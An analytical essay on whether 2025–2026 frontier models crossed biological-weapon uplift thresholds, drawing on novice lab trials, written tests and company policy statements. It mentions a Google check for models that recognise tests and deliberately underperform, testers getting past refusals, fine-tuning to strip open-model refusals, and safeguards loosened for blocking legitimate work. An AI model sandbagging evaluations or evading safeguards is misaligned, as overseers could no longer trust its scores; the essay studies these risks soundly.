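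The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. These errors should make us cautious about expert opinion on what novices can do, including the opinions that informed the 2025 declarations.

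### Why didn't the models help more?

Sceptics could read the trial as confirming that lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to find the models less helpful.

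*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, complicates that reading. It re-examines the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one part of the DNA task: choosing the right components and method before doing any laboratory work. A computer can do this part entirely, so a capable model should have been able to help.

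According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this stage used the wrong components in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%. The rate had appeared to be 21%, with most failures coming from the laboratory work, because the original records counted 56 of the 60 as having chosen correctly. Many of those 56 had requested several components, with the right ones among them.

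Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, which probably caused some of the failures that looked like clumsiness. The 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the more able ones. Even so, the analysis weakens the claim that a lack of hands-on skill alone held participants back. It also means that better models could raise success rates without any improvement in participants' hands-on skill.

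The trial gives some support to each side of the tacit knowledge dispute. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. That fits the estimate by Jia and colleagues that basic skills take weeks to learn. But few people completed the harder tasks, with or without AI.

### What a trial of this size could have missed

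Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In the internet group, doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and tripling them would raise it to about 17%. Even the smaller increase would matter a great deal for public safety.

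The few people who might succeed are even harder to detect, and the danger comes from them rather than from the average novice. If AI made one novice in 1,000 capable of something dangerous, a group of 77 would include such a person only about 7% of the time, and nobody could distinguish that person's success from luck.

The conditions also differed from a real attempt, some making the work easier and others making it harder. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to join the tasks into one project. Completing the core tasks is therefore much easier than making a weapon. But participants could not study at home, and their 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work, whereas Anthropic's definition of CBRN-3 allows up to a year. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never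 uploaded an image, although the models might have been able to help from a photograph. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR that researchers don't yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

### Larger gains on paper and on screen

Written trials did not always show large gains. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment that found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports small, statistically insignificant gains in a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. By 2025, people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group in Anthropic's planning trial. But OpenAI's quizzes showed little gain from ChatGPT Agent, which had its safeguards on.

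The technology company Scale AI and SecureBio ran the largest test of novices on computer-based biology. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people questions and tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks and mostly worked either only with AI or only without it. Participants working with AI could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

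| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That number is an odds ratio, which is somewhat larger than the ratio of scores. Average accuracy rose roughly 3.4-fold, or 12 percentage points, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a large gain, and even the bottom of the interval is well above no effect.

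However, a person can do well on such tests by passing on a model's answer. The models alone often outscored the novices using them, and novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The trial therefore shows that people without training can get expert-level answers from a model, but not that they understood the answers or could use them in a laboratory. On one long virology task, the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed to search for it. Some model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected that task.

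Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But much of the material consisted of questions about legitimate laboratory work, which a well-designed safeguard might rightly allow, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the safeguards hardly hindered misuse.

In two trials in 2026, Anthropic gave harder written tasks to people with doctorates in biology. In the first, participants wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus already described in published research. Those using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the second, participants devised catastrophic scenarios, and Anthropic found critical shortcomings in every plan, including those written by models working alone.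 Specialists in the field, by contrast, could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios.

The chance of a flawless plan might change much faster than the average number of critical failures. If these failures occurred randomly and independently, an average of 6.6 would leave about one protocol in 700 with none, and an average of 4.3 about one in 70. Real failures are not independent, so these figures only illustrate how a model could make a working plan many times more likely while a small trial still recorded no successes.

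### What this means for Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent

The trials' results can be reconciled. Mid-2025 models gave novices much better answers and plans, and probably helped them a little in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, similarly suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for laboratory work. In a written test, a good answer from the model completes most of the task. In a laboratory, the novice also has to ask the right question, notice when the answer is wrong, and carry out the procedure, so some of the benefit of better knowledge is lost at each stage.

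For Opus 4, we can roughly compare Active Site's laboratory trial with Anthropic's cutoff of 2.8 times. The trial suits that figure better than the written planning trial did, although it did not require participants to obtain their materials. Its combined estimate for the core tasks was 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which suggests that the models of mid-2025 were below Anthropic's cutoff. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's ratio was based on scores and Active Site's on how many people finished, and because participants used several companies' models, not Opus 4 alone.

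The evidence on ChatGPT Agent is less direct, because the models listed for the laboratory trial include the closely related o3 but not the agent itself. The agent's stronger literature searches might have helped participants choose the right components, but they would have been less useful for the hands-on lab work.

The trials therefore make it less likely that either system could have taken an average novice most of the way to a weapon in 2025. They don't make the companies' caution unreasonable, because neither company had these results when it decided, and a doubling of a small chance of success would still have been compatible with them. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate fell only from 0.3%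 to 0.2%, and more of them left their estimate unchanged than lowered it.

### How far models have moved since

METR notes that companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year. Righetti proposed repeating such studies about every six months. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only slow change, predicting that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

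That may prove too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and that they handled badly worded questions much better, which matters most for novices. The researchers assessed the quality of the models' advice but did not test it with new novices in a laboratory.

Developers have also begun to test models on more of the practical laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw results from routine experiments. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and describes where models still fall short. OpenAI also tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

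Automation could eventually make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into DNA experiments. Users need less expertise than before, but people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. AutoDNA's developers have not measured how much it would help a novice.

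## Were these the first models with the capability?

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first companies to declare that a released model might help a novice make a biological weapon, but earlier models may have had the same ability. The date of a declaration depends on when a company tests its model, how much doubt it tolerates and whether it publishes its findings, so a model could have the ability for months before anyone announced it.

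The human trials don't show which model first had the capability, because participants used several companies' models together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, lists Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the models in Zhang and colleagues' test of novices. Participants got access to Opus 4 only halfway through the test, so at least part of the large gain in accuracy probably came from models that no company had declared dangerous.

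### OpenAI's earlier models

OpenAI had been warning about its own models since February 2025. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a research tool that ran on an early version of o3 and was later built into ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI rated the tool Medium for chemical and biological risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. But several of the company's biology tests suggested that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", which was the threshold for a High rating. OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

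Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could have released a model rated High only if safeguards reduced the risk to Medium or lower. The company said it was investing more in safeguards and called for tighter physical security around materials that could contribute to a weapon. Outside testers seeking several kinds of harmful advice got past some of deep research's refusals.

When OpenAI released o3 in April, it repeated the "on the cusp" warning almost word for word and again placed the model below High. But it added a monitor that could block answers about biological threats, so o3 had some of the protection that ChatGPT Agent later received. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High, though it did about as well as o3 on most of the published tests.

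OpenAI was still using the phrase in August, about GPT-5, but by then it also applied the High label. Either the phrase covered a wide range of capability or OpenAI had become less willing to take the risk. Neither explanation establishes when its models crossed the threshold.

SecureBio thought ChatGPT Agent's main advance over o3 was combining many sources. It also found the system more accurate than released models at identifying which courses of action would do the most harm for the least effort. But deep research had been searching and combining sources since February, and OpenAI's published figures compare ChatGPT Agent with o3, not with deep research. ChatGPT Agent could also operate a visual browser, so it was probably more capable overall. Still, some of the ability that worried SecureBio may have been available to paying customers months before OpenAI applied the High label.

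AI Lab Watch concluded that OpenAI had never ruled out dangerous biological capabilities in its earlier models. That seems right. OpenAI could say that it hadn't found o3 to be High, but it could hardly claim that o3 was safely below the threshold while describing it as on the cusp.

The order of the declarations therefore depends partly on the rulebooks. If OpenAI had followed Anthropic's "act as though" rule, it might have had to make its declaration about deep research in February. (It might also have found a way not to. Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 under that rule in the same month, on evidence that was not much clearer.)

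### Did models from 2024 already raise the risk?

Brent and McKelvey, writing for the American research organisation RAND, argue that models released in 2024 already increased the risk of biological weapons, and that the developers' safety assessments missed the increase.

The researchers used past cases and published accounts of laboratory work, rather than a trial, to work out what a successful weapons effort needs, and picked out the elements a model can convey in words. They then asked three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) for help with a demanding piece of virology. They judged that all three could guide a user through it accurately.

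This method's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift. Active Site's trial, whose participants had stronger models than these, suggests that accurate instructions may also help a novice less than one would expect. Meta also ran a planning exercise with its Llama 3 model in 2024. Teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, and Meta found no significant benefit from the model.

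*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, reports that a US national commission on biotechnology also disagreed with them. As of late 2024, the commission saw no meaningful increase in risk from AI models compared with information that people could already find. Part of the support for that view came from RAND itself, where a different team had run the 2023 experiment on written attack plans.

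Some of this disagreement is about timing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts an earlier review, which found no support for a significant increase in risk from public models, with a later finding that recent models can give motivated people significant guidance. Both could have been correct at the time. The two sides also use different standards. A model that raises a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 has increased the risk, but few people would call that "significant" help in the sense of CBRN-3.

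Brent and McKelvey's claim is plausible if it means only that models from 2024 may have helped somewhat. GPT-4o already beat the human average on OpenAI's virology questions, so some of the relevant knowledge was available from models that year. But Brent and McKelvey's evidence does not show that those models gave novices the kind of help that the companies' thresholds describe.

International assessments have stayed cautious. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that general-purpose AI was lowering some barriers for novices and experts, and warned that large-scale risks from near-future models were becoming harder to rule out. It also noted that governments and companies keep key evidence confidential and that the law or safety rules often forbid the most relevant tests, which helps explain why such disputes last so long. An October update,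 *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), came about five months after Opus 4 went on sale but still put the danger in the future. It said that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" and called the evidence "limited and contested".

If AI of any kind counted, there would be earlier candidates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers took a drug-discovery model, rewarded it for toxicity instead of medical benefit, and got 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in six hours. But that model was a specialist tool used by specialists, and it produced only designs on a computer, so it would not have met either company's threshold.

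### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind made a similar declaration on 1 August 2025, fifteen days after the launch of ChatGPT Agent. Its policy sets "critical capability levels", which work much like Anthropic's capability thresholds, and lower "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) states that the model had "enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios and stages" to be at the alert threshold. The company added that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the critical level, and that it was taking a precautionary approach.

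This position was almost the same as Anthropic's on Opus 4, but it attracted far less attention. The critical level was also similar to CBRN-3. A model would reach it if its help with scientific protocols substantially increased the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties, compared with not using generative AI.

Google relied mainly on expert opinion. Eight internal and seven external experts worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would improve a motivated attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the attacker's chances without AI, but thought the model helped substantially more than web searches in some parts of the process. Google did not publish their estimates.

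Other results were more mixed. Deep Think beat Google's earlier models on every multiple-choice biology and chemistry test the company reported. Its longer answers were often more detailed, and some were potentially usable, but they did not consistently get a user past all the main obstacles. Outside testers found occasional errors that only an expert would notice. Such errors hinder novices most, so this finding counts against the model having reached Google's critical level.

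Google's protections were weaker than Anthropic's, at least on paper. Google listed safeguards on the model's answers, monitoring, account bans and continual testing, but published almost nothing about how well they worked. Its policy required only the second of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to protect against opportunistic professional attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is also meant to protect against criminal groups that target the company.

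Three months later, Google reversed its assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that "subsequent analysis confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. It also places Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, below even the alert threshold. Between the two assessments, Google had rewritten its policy:

| | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 |
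|---|---|---|
| Whom the model would have to help | People with few resources | People with few or moderate resources |
| What the help would have to do | Substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties | Add expected harm on a severe scale, in set scenarios |
| Experts' view of the help | Substantial in some stages | Minimal, mostly saved time |
| Alert threshold | Reached | Not reached |
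| Critical level | Not ruled out at first, later judged not reached | Not reached |

Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on LAB-Bench and did no worse than Deep Think on SecureBio's virology questions, yet Google gave it a more reassuring assessment. Google said its new method estimates the extra harm a model would cause in the real world, instead of looking mainly at what the model can do. That may well be a better approach. But because Google changed both the method and the model, outsiders can't tell whether the August alert was a false alarm or whether the same model would not have triggered one under the new rules. Google did not describe the analysis that cleared Deep Think.

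Some of the new evidence was better than anything available in August. Google considered early results from a laboratory trial of novices that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, a close relative of Deep Think. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, which appears to be the one Active Site later published. Outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training but helped people with less training little and sometimes made them worse off. ChatGPT Agent's expert testers had held a similar view about who would benefit.

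Google kept its safeguards anyway, and it now has an explicit category for models that it "cannot rule out being at" a critical level. Its testing has also become more elaborate. The chapter on these weapons in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a check for whether the model recognises tests and deliberately does badly on them. A model that did so could score low on a rule-out test and still be dangerous.

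### Companies that published less

By late summer 2025, xAI had joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in saying that its most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. As recently as June, Ho and Berg had not been able to find any published information on whether xAI tested for biological risk.

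xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, about six weeks after xAI released Grok 4 to the public. If Grok 4 did have dangerous capabilities, the public could use it in early July, a week before ChatGPT Agent and well before xAI published an account of the risks. xAI said it had "deployed filters" against abuse related to biological and chemical weapons. The forum post objects that the company did not explain what the filters were or how well they worked, whereas OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published reasonable evidence about theirs.

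xAI has since published more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, includes an assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities. In September 2026, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported that the company LatchBio had tested Grok 4.6 and found it the best of the models it compared at refusing disguised hazardous requests while still completing routine biology. That is good news about the safeguards. A refusal score says little about how much the model could help someone if the refusals failed, which is what the 2025 thresholds were about.

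Meta and the Chinese developers published much less about what their models could do, although their models matter more in one respect, because many are free to download. Meta said that it had run expert-designed tests of chemical and biological risk on Llama 4, released in April 2025, but did not publish the results with the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten published biological and chemical tests for Anthropic's Opus 4 and "None" for DeepSeek's R1. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, was also on Ho and Berg's list of companies that had published nothing.

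The best public information about Chinese models in 2025 came from researchers outside the companies that made them. In July, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported tests of Chinese and American models, which it sorted into green, yellow and red zones of risk, with none in the red zone. For biology and chemistry, it could not rule out that most belonged in the yellow zone, where it recommends stronger safeguards. The laboratory said firmer conclusions would need more detailed study.

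A company that neither tests its models nor publishes the results will never make a precautionary declaration, however capable its models are. A developer's silence is therefore not evidence that its models were weak, and "first declared" means only first among the companies that test their models and publish the results.

### Why downloadable weights matter

When a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can refuse requests, block answers, ban users and fix weaknesses as people find them. It loses these powers when it lets people download the weights. Users can remove the refusals with modest extra training, nobody monitors what they ask, and the company can't recall the copies. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data still offers some protection, but users can train the model on the missing material or give it the relevant documents.

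An open model is therefore similar to the helpful-only models that companies use in their tests. Participants in Anthropic's tests wrote better plans with an unprotected version of Opus 4, which the public could not get. Anyone could get an open model that reached the same level, so the date that happens may matter more for public safety than the date a protected model reaches it.

The case for releasing weights is that researchers can study models closely, adapt them cheaply and run them privately. The *International AI Safety Report* says the balance of risks and benefits is still debated, particularly for AI tools that design biological and chemical structures. It also warns that policies may be too slow if they depend on people noticing a risk and then stepping in. Once a model's weights are public, people can do very little to intervene.

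OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried, before the release, to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger of the two models. They gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, rewarding it for doing well. This was a much more demanding test than only removing the refusals, because it also aimed to add ability.

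Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3 on the biology tests, and OpenAI concluded that it was below High. The fine-tuned version may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models, including some from Chinese developers, but it did not substantially advance what was available.

The test was good, and other developers of open models should copy it, because few attackers could train a model as well as OpenAI's researchers can. The conclusion is weaker than the method because it assumes that o3 was a safe point of comparison. OpenAI had described o3 as on the cusp of High, so a model that performed worse than o3 may have been only slightly below that threshold, and OpenAI could not undo the release.

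OpenAI also reasoned differently about small gains in the two cases. In July, they were its reason for putting safeguards on ChatGPT Agent. In August, gpt-oss was only a minor improvement on other open models, and OpenAI counted this in favour of releasing it. That is defensible, because withholding one more model protects people very little if they can already download something nearly as capable. But if every developer of open models reasons this way, the best open model can cross the threshold in small steps, without any single release looking like the cause.

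The gpt-oss results also suggest roughly how far open models lagged in biology. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. If a specially trained open model was still worse than o3 in August, and other open models were no better, then open models were at least three and a half months behind. This is a minimum because the test did not show when they would catch up. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were an average of about three months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks. The lag in biology could be longer, particularly if developers filter their training data or concentrate on mathematics and programming.

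By December 2026, more than eighteen months had passed since Anthropic released Opus 4, about six times Epoch AI's general estimate of how far open models lag behind. Even if open models were a year behind in biology, they would have matched Opus 4 in May 2026. People can therefore probably already download a model with the biological abilities that led Anthropic to activate ASL-3, and use it without any of the ASL-3 protections.

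## Did the companies later settle whether the threshold had been crossed?

Neither company appears to have withdrawn its designation or published a later finding on whether Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT Agent crossed the threshold. Anthropic has come closest to a verdict, but that verdict was about Claude Mythos 5.1, a much stronger model from September 2026, and Anthropic hedged it elsewhere in the same document.

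### What happened to the protections on Opus 4

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might lift the ASL-3 protections. Instead, it extended them to Opus 4.1 and its successors. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable model the company still ran under ASL-2 in February 2026. ASL-3, which Anthropic had first applied only to Opus 4, therefore covered all its more capable models by then.

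Anthropic seems never to have reached a conclusion on Opus 4. In September 2026, it still said it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having the dangerous ability. It would have had no reason to use that wording if it had confirmed the ability or ruled it out.

Anthropic has since loosened some of its biology safeguards because they blocked too much legitimate work, not because a test had cleared a model. Since June 2026, it has released its strongest models in two versions. Fable is for the public, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In August, it cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology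 safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

### How the February 2026 policy changed the question

Under its old policy, Anthropic had to decide which safety level each model needed, so it organised its testing around whether a model had crossed a threshold. Under the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic must still address that question, but it no longer names the thresholds after safety levels. It also puts more weight on estimating the overall risk from all its models, taking their protections into account. It planned to publish these estimates every three to six months.

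Under this approach, a model can cross a threshold while the risk stays low, if the protections work. In the February report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In April, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the first under the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold where it already has the protections it needs, because that question is "less load-bearing".

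Anthropic also renamed and reworded the thresholds:

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | CBRN-3: significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making, obtaining or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | CBRN-4: raising a team of newly qualified PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme |
| April 2026 | CB-1: significant help to the same people in creating or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | CB-2: significant help to groups such as expert-backed teams in making and deploying weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
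| September 2026 | CB-1: unchanged | CB-2: replacing the scarce experts who are now the main barrier to developing catastrophic new weapons |

CB-1 is close to CBRN-3 but slightly harder to cross. It leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, and it specifies weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The 2025 policy worded CBRN-3 in two ways, and Anthropic kept the stricter wording, which requires the help to extend to deploying the weapons.

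Anthropic also clarified that it still measures a model's help against the tools of 2023, "when AI models were much less capable". This suggests that the comparison includes that year's chatbots, although Anthropic's 2025 announcement had suggested that it didn't.

### Anthropic's wording, model by model

Anthropic's statements about known weapons became firmer over sixteen months:

| Date | Model | Anthropic's position on known weapons |
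|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Opus 4 | Could not clearly rule out the risk |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Applied ASL-3 "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | "Hard to be confident" whether a model passes CB-1 |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Treated it as having CB-1 capabilities |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | "We judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities" |

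The phrase about Opus 4.6 probably isn't a finding, though it sounds like one. Anthropic then said that the model's strong performance across many tests, including ordinary ones, called for a full assessment. Its conclusions on weapons covered only CBRN-4.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the scores it would consider notable, and the model reached most of them. Over a dozen experts rated from 0 to 4 how much the model would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic had decided that a median of 2 or more would be a "meaningful signal" of ability at the CB-1 level, and the median was 2. Even so, Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed CB-1.

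Five months later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capabilities. Its results on the same measures had hardly changed:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos 5.1, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of the help, 0 to 4 | Median of 2 or more | 2 | 2 (biology experts) |
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
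| Virology Capabilities Test | At least 0.221, the expert average | 0.574 | 0.58 |
| DNA-screening task | Success on all ten pathogens by at least one method | Not reached | Not reached (one of ten) |
| Written virology protocol by PhD biologists | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 4.3 | No trial reported |

Biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated Mythos 5.1 the same or lower. Of three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and one gave it a score of 0. Anthropic had also updated the Virology Capabilities Test and did not consider the small differences between recent models meaningful.

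The firmer wording therefore doesn't seem to rest on new evidence about known weapons. Anthropic's stated reason is that Mythos 5.1 is generally more capable than models it had already treated as having CB-1 capabilities. That is a good reason to keep the protections, but it can't establish that Mythos 5.1 has those capabilities, because Anthropic had only assumed, as a precaution, that the earlier models had them.

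Anthropic is also less certain in the rest of the document than in its summary. In the detailed section, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold, and it concludes from the test results that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" it.

The summary even describes CB-1 as easier to reach than the formal definition does. In the summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. The formal definition requires significant help that extends to deployment, with weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The summary is probably a loose simplification of Anthropic's position rather than a new finding.

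The verdict may still be right. Mythos 5.1 is much stronger than the models in the laboratory trial of novices, and the results of that trial were already compatible with a modest benefit. But CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training, and neither the April nor the September system card reports a trial of how much the model helps such people make a known weapon. Anthropic's main human trials in April used biologists with doctorates. Despite its faults, the planning trial for Opus 4 matched the threshold more closely than the human tests in either card.

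Anthropic kept the same arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the public version and an application process for organisations that want to use Mythos in biomedical research.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI repeated its position once, in August 2025, when it treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it had no definitive evidence. In later public statements, it disclosed less about its position.

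In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important points about the safety of the launch, and biology is not among them. The overview neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 wording, and it gives no sign that OpenAI has settled whether the threshold had been crossed. OpenAI has continued to test for biological risk, and was still measuring its models' laboratory skills for GPT-6.2.

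OpenAI did reach a firm conclusion on cybersecurity: GPT-6 Astra meets its Critical threshold, a level above High. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Cybersecurity is much easier to judge because a company can test the dangerous ability itself. It can give a model real software in an isolated system and check whether its attack works. Nobody can ethically ask a novice to build a biological weapon, so companies rely on written plans, harmless stand-ins and expert opinion. OpenAI's verdict on Astra suggests that companies are willing to announce that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold when they have direct evidence.

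### Why a firm verdict may never come

Once a company has added protections to a model, testing whether the model needed them rarely changes what the company does. Suppose Anthropic would lift its protections only if it put the chance that a model had crossed CB-1 below 5%, and it currently puts the chance at 60%. A good trial might move that estimate to 40% or 80%, and Anthropic would keep the protections either way.

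The trial would also be expensive and slow, and companies might replace the models before it ended, as happened during Active Site's study of novices. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious tests, such as uplift trials, for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment.

Cheaper tests can't settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, since most of them can only rule out danger. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic dropped the tests on which Opus 4.5 had already reached the maximum useful score. It acknowledged that its judgments increasingly depend on opinion rather than easily interpreted results.

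OpenAI worked harder to determine whether its downloadable gpt-oss models had crossed the threshold, because it could not safeguard them after release and its decision to release them depended on the answer. It had described no comparable effort for ChatGPT Agent, which it could still safeguard after release.

Anthropic's reasoning is sensible for a company deciding how to protect its next model, but it assumes that the protections work. The Next Web reported that they did not cover Anthropic's contractors for eleven months. The danger this created depended largely on whether the unprotected models could help a novice. Classifiers had made that question seem less important, and Anthropic had stopped giving it priority while some people were using its models without those classifiers.

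Governments and developers of open models also need to know whether the threshold has been crossed, and they can't find out from a company that has decided to protect its models either way. There is therefore a stronger case for funding outside trials than for expecting Anthropic or OpenAI to run them.

### The next threshold

Companies have turned their attention to novel weapons, where a finding could still change what they do. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but said this was "less clear" than it would like. The company had a limited understanding of who might attempt such an attack and which abilities they would need, partly because it lacked access to restricted information.

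The possible harm is also much larger. Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), that each potential attacker has a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, that each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and that a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each attacker. The overall estimates Mowshowitz quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten potential attackers.

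thezvi considers these figures too low, partly because large states seem more likely than that to make an attempt if they expect to succeed. Even at 1 in 50 per decade, though, the risk would justify a great deal of caution.

In April, Anthropic admitted that on a "very literal reading" of CB-2, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the relevant groups, because they made skilled people more productive. It said it had meant much greater help, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the policy. It had done so by August, when its *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for novel weapons.

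The test under the new definition is whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. thezvi accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries that it leaves out other ways a model could help. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and to add protections if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. He thinks this approach has mostly led to good decisions so far, but objects that thresholds set in advance are not meant to be used this way.

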